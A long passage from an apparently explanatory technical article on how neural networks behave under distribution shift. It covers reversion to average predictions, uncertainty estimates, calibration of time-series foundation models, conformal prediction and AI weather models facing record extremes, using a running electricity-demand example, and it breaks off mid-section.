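Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear step such as ReLU. Kang and colleagues propose that reversion happens in stages:

1. Training concentrates the weights on a few directions, the ones in which the features of training inputs lie.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller values.
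3. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further.
4. By the last layers, the output comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input and add up to something close to the OCS.

Suppose the utility's network reads a weather map with thousands of grid points. Its last layer has a bias of 3,225 MW and a weight vector of length 70. On a familiar kind of hot day, the feature vector has length 5 and points in the same direction as the weights, so the layer adds 70 × 5 = 350 MW and forecasts 3,575 MW. On a day with a strange weather pattern, the feature vector is just as long, but its component along the weights is only 0.5. The layer adds 70 × 0.5 = 35 MW and forecasts 3,260 MW, which is close to demand on an average day.

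The researchers measured these stages in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened, and a smaller share of the features lay in the main directions of the weights. They also calculated what the networks would output if a late layer received no signal, and it was close to the OCS. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection, followed the same trends. So did networks with layer normalisation, another type of normalisation or none, which suggests that reversion doesn't depend on normalisation.

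Kang and colleagues also prove three results about a simplified case. The networks have ReLU units and no biases, except in the third result, where they have a single bias at the end. They sort inputs of limited length into two categories, and training proceeds in infinitesimally small steps.

The first result is that if the network fits enough training data by a clear margin, its features for familiar inputs must be large on average. The second is that in sufficiently deep and wide networks, each layer has one special direction, and the final output is small if the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction in even one layer. The third is that the bias at the end is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training cases that the network classifies by the narrowest margin.

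None of this proves that networks revert to the OCS. The measurements support the idea that unfamiliar inputs miss the special direction, but it is still a hypothesis. Reversion to the OCS also requires the narrow-margin cases to have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. If 90% of all cases are negative but the narrow-margin cases are split evenly, the bias is zero and favours neither category, while the OCS strongly favours the negative one.

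Some later work on kernels supports part of this account. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) argues that unfamiliar inputs fall outside the directions the training data fill, and so receive "weak or ambiguous corrections" from what the network has learned. Weak corrections would fit the fading signal, but ambiguous ones could shift a prediction in any direction.

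### Using reversion to make a model abstain

If a network's fallback depends on its loss, a designer can choose a loss whose optimal constant solution (OCS) is a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model earns +1 for naming the correct category of an image, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's best guess is correct with probability p, guessing earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, so guessing beats abstaining only if p is above 80%.

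One of their models is trained with squared error to predict the reward for each possible action, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. The reward is 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. CIFAR10 has ten equally common categories, so the average reward for naming any particular one is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A model that reverts to the OCS will therefore abstain, and it doesn't have to revert very far. If it predicts a reward of 0.9 for "automobile" on a clear photograph, moving just over a fifth of the way towards −3.5 brings that prediction below zero.

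An ordinary classifier trained on the same images learns only which category is correct. Abstaining is never the correct category, so its optimal constant solution (OCS) gives equal probability to all ten categories, and the classifier still picks one however strange the image becomes.

On four datasets, the researchers compared both models with an "oracle", a classifier whose probabilities they had calibrated on the shifted test data. The oracle abstained whenever its confidence fell below the best threshold for these rewards. No real user could build it, because it requires labelled examples of the shift in advance. On familiar images, all three earned similar rewards. As the shift grew, the reward predictor abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the ordinary classifier, beating it by much more than it trailed the oracle.

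The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, though. A user could tell it to abstain below 80% confidence, and if its probabilities drift towards 10% each, that rule would work on unfamiliar images too. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably no better than the best existing ones, and that they meant to show how the loss affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The comparison does show this, since the models had similar rewards on familiar data and very different ones on unfamiliar data.

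Whether the fallback is safe depends on the rewards and the training data. If the reward for a wrong answer were −0.1 instead of −4, naming any category would score 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 on average, slightly more than abstaining, so the OCS would be to guess. If the rewards stayed the same but 90% of the training images were automobiles, answering "automobile" would score 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, and a model that reverted to the OCS would label every unfamiliar image an automobile.

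### Why the same network can also produce extreme forecasts

These findings seem to conflict with the theorems about ReLU networks because the two cover different kinds of input. The theorems show that a network's forecasts can grow without limit, and its confidence can approach 100%, when a single input is multiplied by larger and larger factors. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content or style of an image while its pixels stayed within their normal range.

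Both effects can occur in one network. In the weather-map example, the strange map added only 35 MW to the forecast. If a units error multiplied every value on that map by 100, the features would grow by about the same factor (ignoring the biases in earlier layers). The last layer would then add 3,500 MW and forecast 6,725 MW.

In their work on layer normalisation, Ziomek and colleagues suggest that high dimensions matter because, with very many inputs, the kernel of a wide ReLU network is nearly constant unless the inputs are large. Each training case then has about the same influence on every new prediction, so the predictions are nearly the same. Most of the region where this happens may still lie outside the training data. The forecasts are also certain to grow without limit only if the training inputs all point in broadly similar directions, which is very unlikely in high dimensions.

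Rocha and colleagues point instead to normalisation and to the upper limit of 1 on a classifier's probabilities. These limits explain why predictions don't grow without bound, but not why they should approach the average. A classifier can give one class a probability of 99.99%, which is within the limit but can be very far from the optimal constant solution (OCS). Their sigmoid network for x² also levelled off, but far above 3, the average of x² over its training range.

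They also argue that reverting to a constant is in one respect the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to question a plausible value in the middle of the range. An engineer who sees a forecast of 6,725 MW will look for a mistake, but a forecast of 3,260 MW looks normal for a summer day.

For a forecaster, the useful distinction is probably between inputs that lack the patterns the network learned and inputs that contain those patterns more strongly than the training data did. If a model's only input is temperature, 45 °C is just a higher value than those it was trained on, so the findings about images give no reason to expect the model to fall back on an average answer.

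### Exceptions and contrary evidence

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the OCS. The first used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. These images had a higher OOD score than ordinary digits, yet the network's predictions were further from the OCS and its internal signal was stronger. This may be because the search for a misleading image finds features that align closely with the weights.

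The second case involved no adversary. The age-estimation network reverted towards the OCS when the researchers blurred the faces. When they added impulse noise, which speckles an image with stray pixels, it instead predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blur removes the evidence the network uses, while impulse noise may imitate it. A user who knew only that both kinds of image were unfamiliar could not have predicted which way the estimates would move.

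A small network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs can depend on chance. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 ReLU networks that differed only in their random seed. In the training data, an input of 0 always had outcome 0 and an input of 1 always had outcome 1. The two cases were equally common, so the OCS was 50%. All the networks predicted well at 0 and 1, but their predictions between those values varied widely with the seed. Adding a little random noise to the inputs during training made the networks agree much more closely. The experiment shows that reversion isn't a general property of neural networks, but it doesn't refute a claim about high-dimensional ones, because these networks had only one input.

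Müller and colleagues also studied prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which take a whole dataset as input and use it to predict new cases. TabPFN, mentioned in the previous section, is one of them. A PFN learns from a very large number of artificial datasets, and its ideal prediction is an average over all the processes that might have produced the data, weighted by their probability. Its behaviour on unfamiliar datasets varied:

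- After training on sine curves of a single wavelength, a PFN received points from a curve with a different wavelength. It predicted a nearly flat line, which was close to the ideal average.
- After training on step functions, another PFN stayed close to the ideal prediction for likely datasets. For very unlikely ones, it fell back on the outcomes of the nearest observations.

Even the ideal average can get worse with more data if the true process is missing from the artificial datasets. Müller and colleagues give the example of a model that allows for only two kinds of coin, which land heads 30% and 60% of the time. If both are equally likely at first, the model predicts a 45% chance of heads. After 50 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the 60% coin is about 800 times as probable as the 30% coin, and the prediction rises to almost 60%, further from the true 50% than it was at the start.

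The conditions for that theory may also be rarer than they sound. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) warn that these models can fail silently, and propose a way to detect such failures. They briefly retrain part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of cases while staying correct on familiar ones. This should be easier if the network is unsure about the new batch. They prove that the method can separate familiar from unfamiliar batches when the shift is extreme enough. They checked this condition on ten benchmarks, and none met it, although on nine of them the two retraining goals conflicted less for shifted data, as the theory predicts.

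A cautious designer would therefore not rely on the model to revert by itself. Ziomek and colleagues build reversion in with TrustMix. Its default fallback uses the mean and variance of the model's predictions on the training data, which makes it close to the OCS.

### Language models and questions they cannot answer

Developers usually train a language model first on a vast body of text (pretraining) and then on a smaller set of example tasks (fine-tuning). Some fine-tuning questions require facts that the model did not learn during pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the model reduces its loss on these questions by learning what their answers typically look like. It then gives the same kind of answer to other questions beyond its knowledge. In effect, the fallback is still an optimal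 constant solution (OCS), but one that minimizes average loss over only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples instead of the whole training set.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small, old model by current standards, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. Averaging over all the examples in the second version would have given a different result, for instance 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D if half the examples were unfamiliar.

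Developers can partly control the fallback through how they label unfamiliar training examples. On short trivia questions, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar examples gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, spread over familiar and unfamiliar examples, and how often it gave that answer did not depend on how familiar the question was.

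Rewards had a similar effect. Models received +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0.

Longer answers are harder to score by hand, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to rate them. Reward models can also be wrong about unfamiliar material. Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which the unfamiliar examples mostly had low ratings, so that it would fall back on a low rating for unfamiliar material. A language model trained with these ratings wrote biographies in which 64% of the claims were true, compared with 53% using a standard reward model and 47% with ordinary fine-tuning. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%, in the same order.

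The authors point out that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also did not test forecasting. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured unfamiliarity by how little probability the pretrained model gave to the correct answer, which a forecaster cannot calculate until the outcome has occurred.

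## Do a model's error bars widen when they should?

A network that falls back on an average forecast for an unfamiliar day does less harm if its stated uncertainty also rises. The utility's engineers could then see that a forecast of 3,225 MW for the 45 °C day deserved little trust, but they would have no warning if the standard deviation stayed at 60 MW. Whether the uncertainty rises depends on how the model produces its error bars, and most methods don't measure how far an input is from the training data.

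### Four sources of error bars

The simplest method gives the network a second output. One output is the mean forecast μ(x), the other is a standard deviation σ(x), and training minimises the average of

log σ(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ(x)²

The first term favours narrow forecasts, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with σ(x), so the best σ(x) is the typical size of the errors on similar days. Suppose these errors grew steadily from 40 MW at 20 °C to 70 MW at 35 °C. If the network continued this trend, its σ(x) would be 90 MW at 45 °C, but only because ordinary noise happened to rise with temperature. If the errors had shrunk from 70 MW to 40 MW instead, σ(x) at 45 °C would be 20 MW, the network's narrowest error bar. The training set contains no 45 °C day, so nothing in the loss corrects either figure.

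An ensemble adds a measure of disagreement. The engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, give the usual formula for combining M such networks:

σ̂²(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ [ (μ̂(x) − μᵢ(x))² + σᵢ²(x) ]

Here μ̂(x) is the average of the M forecasts. The first term in the brackets is the disagreement between the networks, and the second is the noise each one predicts. Suppose five networks all predict noise of 60 MW. At 30 °C their forecasts differ by a few megawatts, so the combined standard deviation is still about 60 MW. At 45 °C they forecast 3,700, 3,900, 4,100, 4,300 and 4,500 MW. The combined forecast is then 4,100 MW with a standard deviation of 289 MW, so an outcome of 4,300 MW is within one standard deviation.

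The networks' forecasts spread out in this example because the slopes of their last segments differ. But the networks share their data, design and training method, so they can also make the same mistake. Five tree ensembles would all forecast about 3,600 MW. Their standard deviation would stay near 60 MW, so 4,300 MW would be almost twelve standard deviations away.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of forecasts from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this during forecasting, runs the network perhaps 100 times, and uses the spread of the results as the error bar. Suppose dropout applies only to the last layer, switches off 10% of the units, and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. A unit that contributes c megawatts then adds c² × 0.1/0.9 to the variance. Fifty units that contribute 7 MW each give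 a spread of about 16 MW. If an unfamiliar weather map reduces each contribution to 0.7 MW, the spread falls to 1.6 MW, so the error bar shrinks when it should grow. The fading signals that Kang and colleagues measured in image networks could have this effect. Inputs that enlarge the contributions would widen the spread instead.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Settings that fit the training data well get more probability, and each setting drawn at random from the distribution gives a forecast. Settings that give similar forecasts for days like those in the training data may give different forecasts for other days, which widens the error bars.

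How much they widen depends on what the model allows for. For a Bayesian straight line with a vague starting assumption, n training days and noise σ, the variance of the forecast at temperature x is

σ² [ 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² ]

For a Bayesian linear regression fitted to 200 days spread evenly from 20 °C to 35 °C, with noise of 60 MW, the standard deviation of the forecast is 60 MW at 30 °C and only 63 MW at 45 °C. The increase correctly reflects uncertainty about the slope, but the model assumes that the relation is a line. An outcome of 4,300 MW at 45 °C is still more than three standard deviations above the forecast of 4,100 MW. A Gaussian process is also Bayesian, but its error bars widen much more because it allows for many other shapes.

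Large networks can also represent many shapes, but computing their exact distribution over weights is impractical. Variational inference approximates it, usually by treating the weights as independent. That can discard combinations of weights that fit the data equally well but give different predictions outside it.

### Tests with shifted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of these methods under shift. They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertisements. They distorted two collections of photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They tested an ordinary network against dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational Bayesian networks and temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant chosen on held-out familiar data.

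Their main measure on the photographs was the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a classifier is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions became stronger. The methods had similarly small calibration errors when the distortions were weak, but the ensembles did best when they were strong. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten or more. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't bring a similar improvement, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come only from their size. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar photographs, but its calibration error rose considerably as the distortions became stronger.

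No method was best throughout. On handwritten digits, the variational Bayesian network was the least accurate on familiar images, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the researchers rotated or moved the digits a lot. A model can therefore be less accurate on familiar inputs and still give more trustworthy probabilities under shift, although digits are an easy task. When given images of letters instead, most methods still made confident predictions.

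A classifier's confidence is only loosely comparable to an error bar in megawatts. Gustafsson and colleagues tested numerical predictions instead, with ten methods and eight image datasets, plus four variants of two of them. Every method issued 90% prediction intervals. Several of the tests moved the outcomes outside their old range, as a heatwave does:

- Networks learned to count cells in images containing 50 to 150 of them. The test images contained between 1 and 200.
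- Networks learned to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle at the end of a contraction, when it is small. The test images showed it just before a contraction, when it is large.

In another dataset, the task was to predict a region's wealth from a satellite photograph, with different African countries in the training and test sets. Gustafsson and colleagues found that the methods were well calibrated on the datasets without a shift, but all ten were highly overconfident on many of the shifted ones. The ten included ensembles, which many researchers consider the best available method. The images were small and the networks are now several years old, so the exact amount of overconfidence may differ in current models. But the training data contained no outcomes of the new size, and newer networks would have the same problem.

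### Calibration of time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on series from many fields, which users can apply to a new series without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of them: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They compared these with ARIMA, a classical method that forecasts a series from its own past, and N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained on each dataset. The six datasets covered online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, reported crimes in New York and US patents.

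Their main measure is the probabilistic calibration error (PCE). If a model is well calibrated, outcomes fall below its predicted 10% quantile 10% of the time, below its 20% quantile 20% of the time, and so on up to 90%. The PCE is the average gap between these expected frequencies and the actual ones over the nine levels. A second measure, the centred calibration error, subtracts the actual coverage of the model's central intervals from their stated coverage, so a positive value means overconfidence.

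On every dataset except patents, the foundation models had a PCE between 1 and 8 percentage points. N-BEATS had 6 to 12 points and ARIMA 13 to 20. The foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, while N-BEATS and ARIMA were underconfident. ARIMA's intervals contained 26 to 41 percentage points more of the outcomes than they should have.

On the patents dataset, all seven models were overconfident, with errors of at least 15 percentage points. N-BEATS had been too cautious on the other five datasets, but here its intervals contained 32 percentage points fewer of the outcomes than they should have, so a user who relied on its usual caution would have been misled. Adler and colleagues call the dataset difficult but did not test whether changes in patenting over the years explain the errors.

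*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reaches a less favourable verdict. It covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, a public collection that includes energy, traffic, weather, finance and sales. Its starting point is that errors can cancel when researchers pool all forecasts. Suppose 70% of outcomes fall below the predicted median one hour ahead and 30% fall below it two hours ahead. The pooled figure is a perfect 50%, but each hour is wrong by 20 points. The paper therefore also computes the error separately for each step ahead, and then separately for different predicted values at each step. These are some of its results, in percentage points:

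| Model | Pooled error | Average error per step | Error at the worst step | Error by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 5.1 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5 (base) | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 | 19.6 |

Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes. Average coverage can also be close to the target when coverage at particular steps is far from it. For hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small's coverage was off by less than 1 percentage point overall, but by as much as 38 points at some hours of the day.

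Adler and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally well calibrated, while the later paper concludes that miscalibration is widespread. But their pooled figures hardly differ. Averaged over Adler and colleagues' six datasets, the PCE is 5.6 points for TiRex and 5.8 for Chronos-Bolt, close to the 5.0 and 5.1 in the table. The two papers disagree mainly about whether a small pooled error is enough, and it isn't enough for a utility that has to buy power for a particular hour. The later paper didn't include ARIMA or N-BEATS, so it doesn't contradict the finding that foundation models are better calibrated than those two.

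Random variation inflates the last column of the table. For TiRex, chance alone would produce about half of the difference between the per-step error and the error by predicted value. The remaining errors form a pattern, at least in the cases the paper examines closely, where the forecasts were too extreme in both directions. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, 29% of traffic speeds exceeded its 90% quantile.

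In both papers, calibration gets worse as forecasts reach further ahead. In Adler and colleagues' tests, the foundation models' errors were still around 5 points or less at 64 steps on three of the datasets. Some models have to forecast 256 steps in blocks. In the simplest version, a model forecasts 64 hours, adds its median forecast to the record, and forecasts the next 64 hours as if that median had been observed. The second block's forecast therefore doesn't include the uncertainty about the first.

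Adler and colleagues tried two ways to preserve uncertainty when a model feeds its forecasts back in as input. One continues from each of the nine predicted quantiles, and the other follows 100 randomly sampled paths. The sampled paths gave better calibration, as did longer blocks, but all the models that fed forecasts back in were still overconfident. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast far ahead without this feedback, tended to be better calibrated. On the 21 GIFT-Eval configurations with both short and long tasks, the pooled error rose from 5.6 points at an average of 49 steps to 9.7 points at 737, and the error at the worst step rose from 13 to 30.

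Neither paper tested the models under a deliberate shift, but *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* offers indirect evidence from a correction based on past data. If 20% of past outcomes fell below a model's 10% quantile, the correction relabels it as the 20% quantile. This cut the pooled error on later forecasts by 37% when the correction was fitted on the earliest fifth of the forecasts, and cut the error by 67% when it was fitted on a random fifth. The paper suggests that the random sample better represented the test period. If so, the models' calibration drifted even in ordinary data, and a correction based on the past became less effective over time.

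### When is an input unfamiliar to a model trained on a huge collection?

The utility can see from its own records that 45 °C is hotter than any day it has recorded. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, point out that a foundation model's training data are so large and varied that it is unclear what the training distribution is, and so what would count as a shift away from it.

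The collection may include demand from cities where 45 °C is common, so the model could have trained on that temperature even though it is new for this city. Foundation models also rescale each series before they forecast it. With an average of 3,225 MW and a standard deviation of 250 MW, a peak of 4,300 MW becomes 4.3. The training data may contain many spikes of that size in web traffic or retail sales, even if none had the same cause. The model might also have trained on heatwaves and on rapid purchases of air conditioners, but never on both in the same series.

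Users can seldom check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Even Adler and colleagues could say only that, to the best of their knowledge, none of the models had been trained on the test datasets, except for two that had been trained on the shop sales data.

Jander and colleagues avoided the problem of definition by generating artificial series whose properties they controlled. One kind alternately rises and falls by about one unit per step, reversing after a fixed number of steps between 5 and 100. They gave 200 steps of such a series to Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 and compared each model's forecast of the next 200 steps with the original pattern, using 50 versions of the noise for each setting. Both models failed suddenly on these reversals, although both had safe settings for steady trends and regular waves. The tests measured whether the forecasts preserved the pattern,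 so they do not show whether the models' error bars widened when the forecasts failed.

A practical answer is to measure an input's familiarity against the user's own records. The 45 °C day would then count as unfamiliar even if the foundation model had trained on a thousand similar days, so some warnings would be unnecessary.

### Deviation scores

A deviation score depends only on how unusual the input is, so it can rise even when the model's error bars stay narrow. Counting the degrees above the hottest recorded day works for a single input, but with several inputs an unusual combination matters too. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

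D(x) = √[ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m) ]

Here m is the average of the training inputs and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. Suppose the utility's hot days have nearly always been humid, with a correlation of 0.9 between temperature and humidity. A day 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.5. An equally hot day with humidity 1.5 standard deviations below average has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.

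Distances between raw inputs don't work well for images and weather maps because they contain too many values, so researchers usually compute distances between the features inside a network. Gustafsson and colleagues tested two such scores. One estimates the density of the training data around the new input's features, and the other measures the distance from those features to their nearest neighbours in the training set.

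The energy score uses a classifier's raw scores s₁, …, s_K, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Energy is computed from a classifier's raw scores and should be strongly negative for familiar inputs. Suppose one input gets scores of 8 and 2, and another gets 1 and −5. The gap between the scores is 6 for both inputs, so the classifier is 99.8% confident in each case. But the energies are −8 and −1, so the second input looks less familiar. This method fails if the scores grow as inputs get further from the training data, as they can in a ReLU network. An extreme input with scores of 80 and 20 has an energy of −80 and looks more familiar than any training case.

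Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would not show whether the forecast is wrong. A 37 °C day is outside the utility's records, but if demand keeps rising at 50 MW per degree, the straight line will forecast it well, and the warning would only waste some of an engineer's time. After many households have installed air conditioning, a 33 °C day still has a deviation score of zero, yet demand is 200 MW higher than before. No score computed from temperature alone can detect this regime change, because 33 °C days are as common as they were.

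Users can combine a score with a forecast in several ways. TrustMix uses the score to set how much of a fallback forecast to mix in. Gustafsson and colleagues used the two feature scores for abstention, with the model issuing an interval only if the input's score was below a threshold. These methods did well compared with the others, but on many datasets they were still overconfident, giving intervals that were too narrow for many inputs that looked familiar enough to pass.

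A model's own uncertainty sometimes carries information that a distance lacks. Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, a project of McGill University and the electricity utility Hydro-Québec, built a library of 17 small Bayesian networks. They had trained each one on a single source, such as sound recordings or the oil temperature of transformers. For each of seven new datasets, they chose a few networks from the library in two ways:

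- The first compared simple statistics of the new data, such as the mean, the percentiles and the correlation between successive values, with those of each source.
- The second measured how much a network's internal features varied across random draws of its weights, and divided this by the variation on the network's own source data. A ratio above 1 meant more uncertainty than on familiar data.

The forecasts had similar errors whether the choice depended on uncertainty or statistical distance, but the 90% intervals contained 89% of outcomes with uncertainty and 82% with distance. This doesn't show that the intervals would still contain about 90% of outcomes after a sudden shift, because Toure and colleagues trained the final forecasting layer on outcomes from each new dataset, which a utility facing its first 45 °C day would not have.

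### Split conformal prediction

Every method so far relies on the model to estimate its own uncertainty. Split conformal prediction instead calculates a margin from past errors, which can be added to any forecast. The engineers train the model on some of their days of data and set aside n others. For each day set aside, they record the size of the error, Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|. They want a margin that has at least a 1 − α probability of covering the next error, where α is 0.1 for 90% intervals.

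The method assumes that the n recorded errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. The next error is as likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Leaving ties aside, each rank has a probability of 1/(n + 1).
2. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error is therefore k/(n + 1).
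3. Choosing k as (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, makes this at least 1 − α.

With 99 recorded errors, k is 90, so if the 90th smallest error is 100 MW, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 100 MW. The method doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the model to be accurate.

The first step fails for the 45 °C day, because the recorded errors come from days of 35 °C or less and there is no reason to think that the new error is equally likely to have any rank among them. The margin is still 100 MW, because it is the same for every input. The interval around the straight line's forecast runs from 4,000 to 4,200 MW and does not contain an outcome of 4,300 MW. This is how the conformal methods that Gustafsson and colleagues tested could have a mathematical guarantee and still be overconfident.

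The guarantee is also only an average over days, so coverage can still be far below 90% on the hot ones.

### Weighting past errors

Weighted conformal prediction extends the guarantee to covariate shift. It gives each recorded error the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) describe how common the inputs x are in the old and the new conditions. Suppose a third of the 99 recorded days were above 30 °C, and the utility expects two thirds of next summer's days to be that hot. Each hot day then gets a weight of 2 and each mild day a weight of 0.5, so errors on hot days count four times as much as errors on mild days. The next day also gets a weight, but its error hasn't been observed yet, so the method treats that error as infinitely large. The margin is the smallest that covers 90% of the total weight, including the next day's.

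For the 45 °C day, p(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined. Suppose the records did include a few comparable days, and the new day had a weight of 20 while the recorded errors had a total weight of 99. The recorded errors would then make up only 83% of the combined weight, so no finite margin could reach 90%, and the interval would be infinitely wide. That interval would correctly reflect how little can be learned from the data about such a day, but it wouldn't help the utility decide how much power to buy.

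The engineers would also need a good estimate of w(x), and the relation between temperature and demand would have to stay the same. If households install air conditioning, that relation changes, and the weights correct only for changes in the distribution of inputs.

### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption that past and future errors are alike, and corrects the intervals as outcomes arrive. It replaces the fixed α with a level α(t) that changes every day:

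α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error)

The error is 1 if the day's outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows the next interval slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady when coverage is 90%.

Suppose the level starts at 0.1 and the first outcomes are all misses. After eleven misses the level is 0.001, so the target coverage for the next interval is 99.9%. After twelve the level is −0.008, which puts the target above 100%, so the interval has to be unlimited. (With only 99 recorded errors, the interval is already unlimited after eleven misses, because k would be 100.) An unlimited interval cannot miss, so the level then rises by 0.001 a day and is positive again after nine days.

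This rule also limits the total number of misses. Adding up the updates over T days gives

number of misses = 0.1T + (α(1) − α(T+1)) / 0.01

The level cannot fall below −0.009, because misses stop once it reaches zero. So if it starts at 0.1, there can be at most 0.1T + 10.9 misses in T days. Over 1,000 days, that is at most 110 misses, or 11% of days, however the weather, demand or the relation between them changes.

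But all the extra misses can come during one heatwave. On its first day, the level is still about 0.1 and the margin about 100 MW. If the forecast is 200 MW too low every day for a week, the level falls from 0.1 to 0.037. If the recorded errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 MW, the margin for the eighth day is only about 125 MW, so the interval misses again if the forecast is still 200 MW too low.

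A larger γ makes the intervals adjust faster. With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row make the next interval infinitely wide. But two misses in a row also happen by chance in an ordinary summer, and the utility would then get useless intervals on days when its forecasts were fine.

Long-run coverage also does not limit the width of the intervals. A forecaster who issues an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an extremely narrow one on the tenth reaches 90% coverage without giving any useful information. Adjusting the intervals also requires observed outcomes. A utility that forecasts daily demand learns each evening whether that day's interval was wide enough. But if it forecasts peak demand ten years ahead to decide whether to build a power station, it must decide before it can observe the first miss.

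## How do AI weather models handle record-breaking events?

The utility's engineers got the figure of 45 °C from a weather service, which got it from its own forecasting model. That model may have no 45 °C day in its training data either. If its temperature forecast were 3 degrees too low, the straight line's demand forecast would fall by another 150 MW.

Weather services now use both physics-based and AI models. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. The laws of motion and energy conservation are the same at 45 °C as at 25 °C, so the model can predict a temperature nobody has recorded. However, it approximates some processes, such as cloud formation, with formulas that may work less well in extreme weather. An AI (or learned) weather model is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts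 the state some hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Developers train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, usually using data from 1979 onwards. The network contains no equations of motion, so its forecasts of new conditions rely on patterns from the past data still applying.

Learned models do better than physics-based models on most average scores. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to a review of 73 studies, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

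### The records of 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this lead holds when the weather falls outside the range of the training data. For each calendar month at each of the 244,450 ERA5 grid cells on land outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They counted any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond one of these limits as a record.

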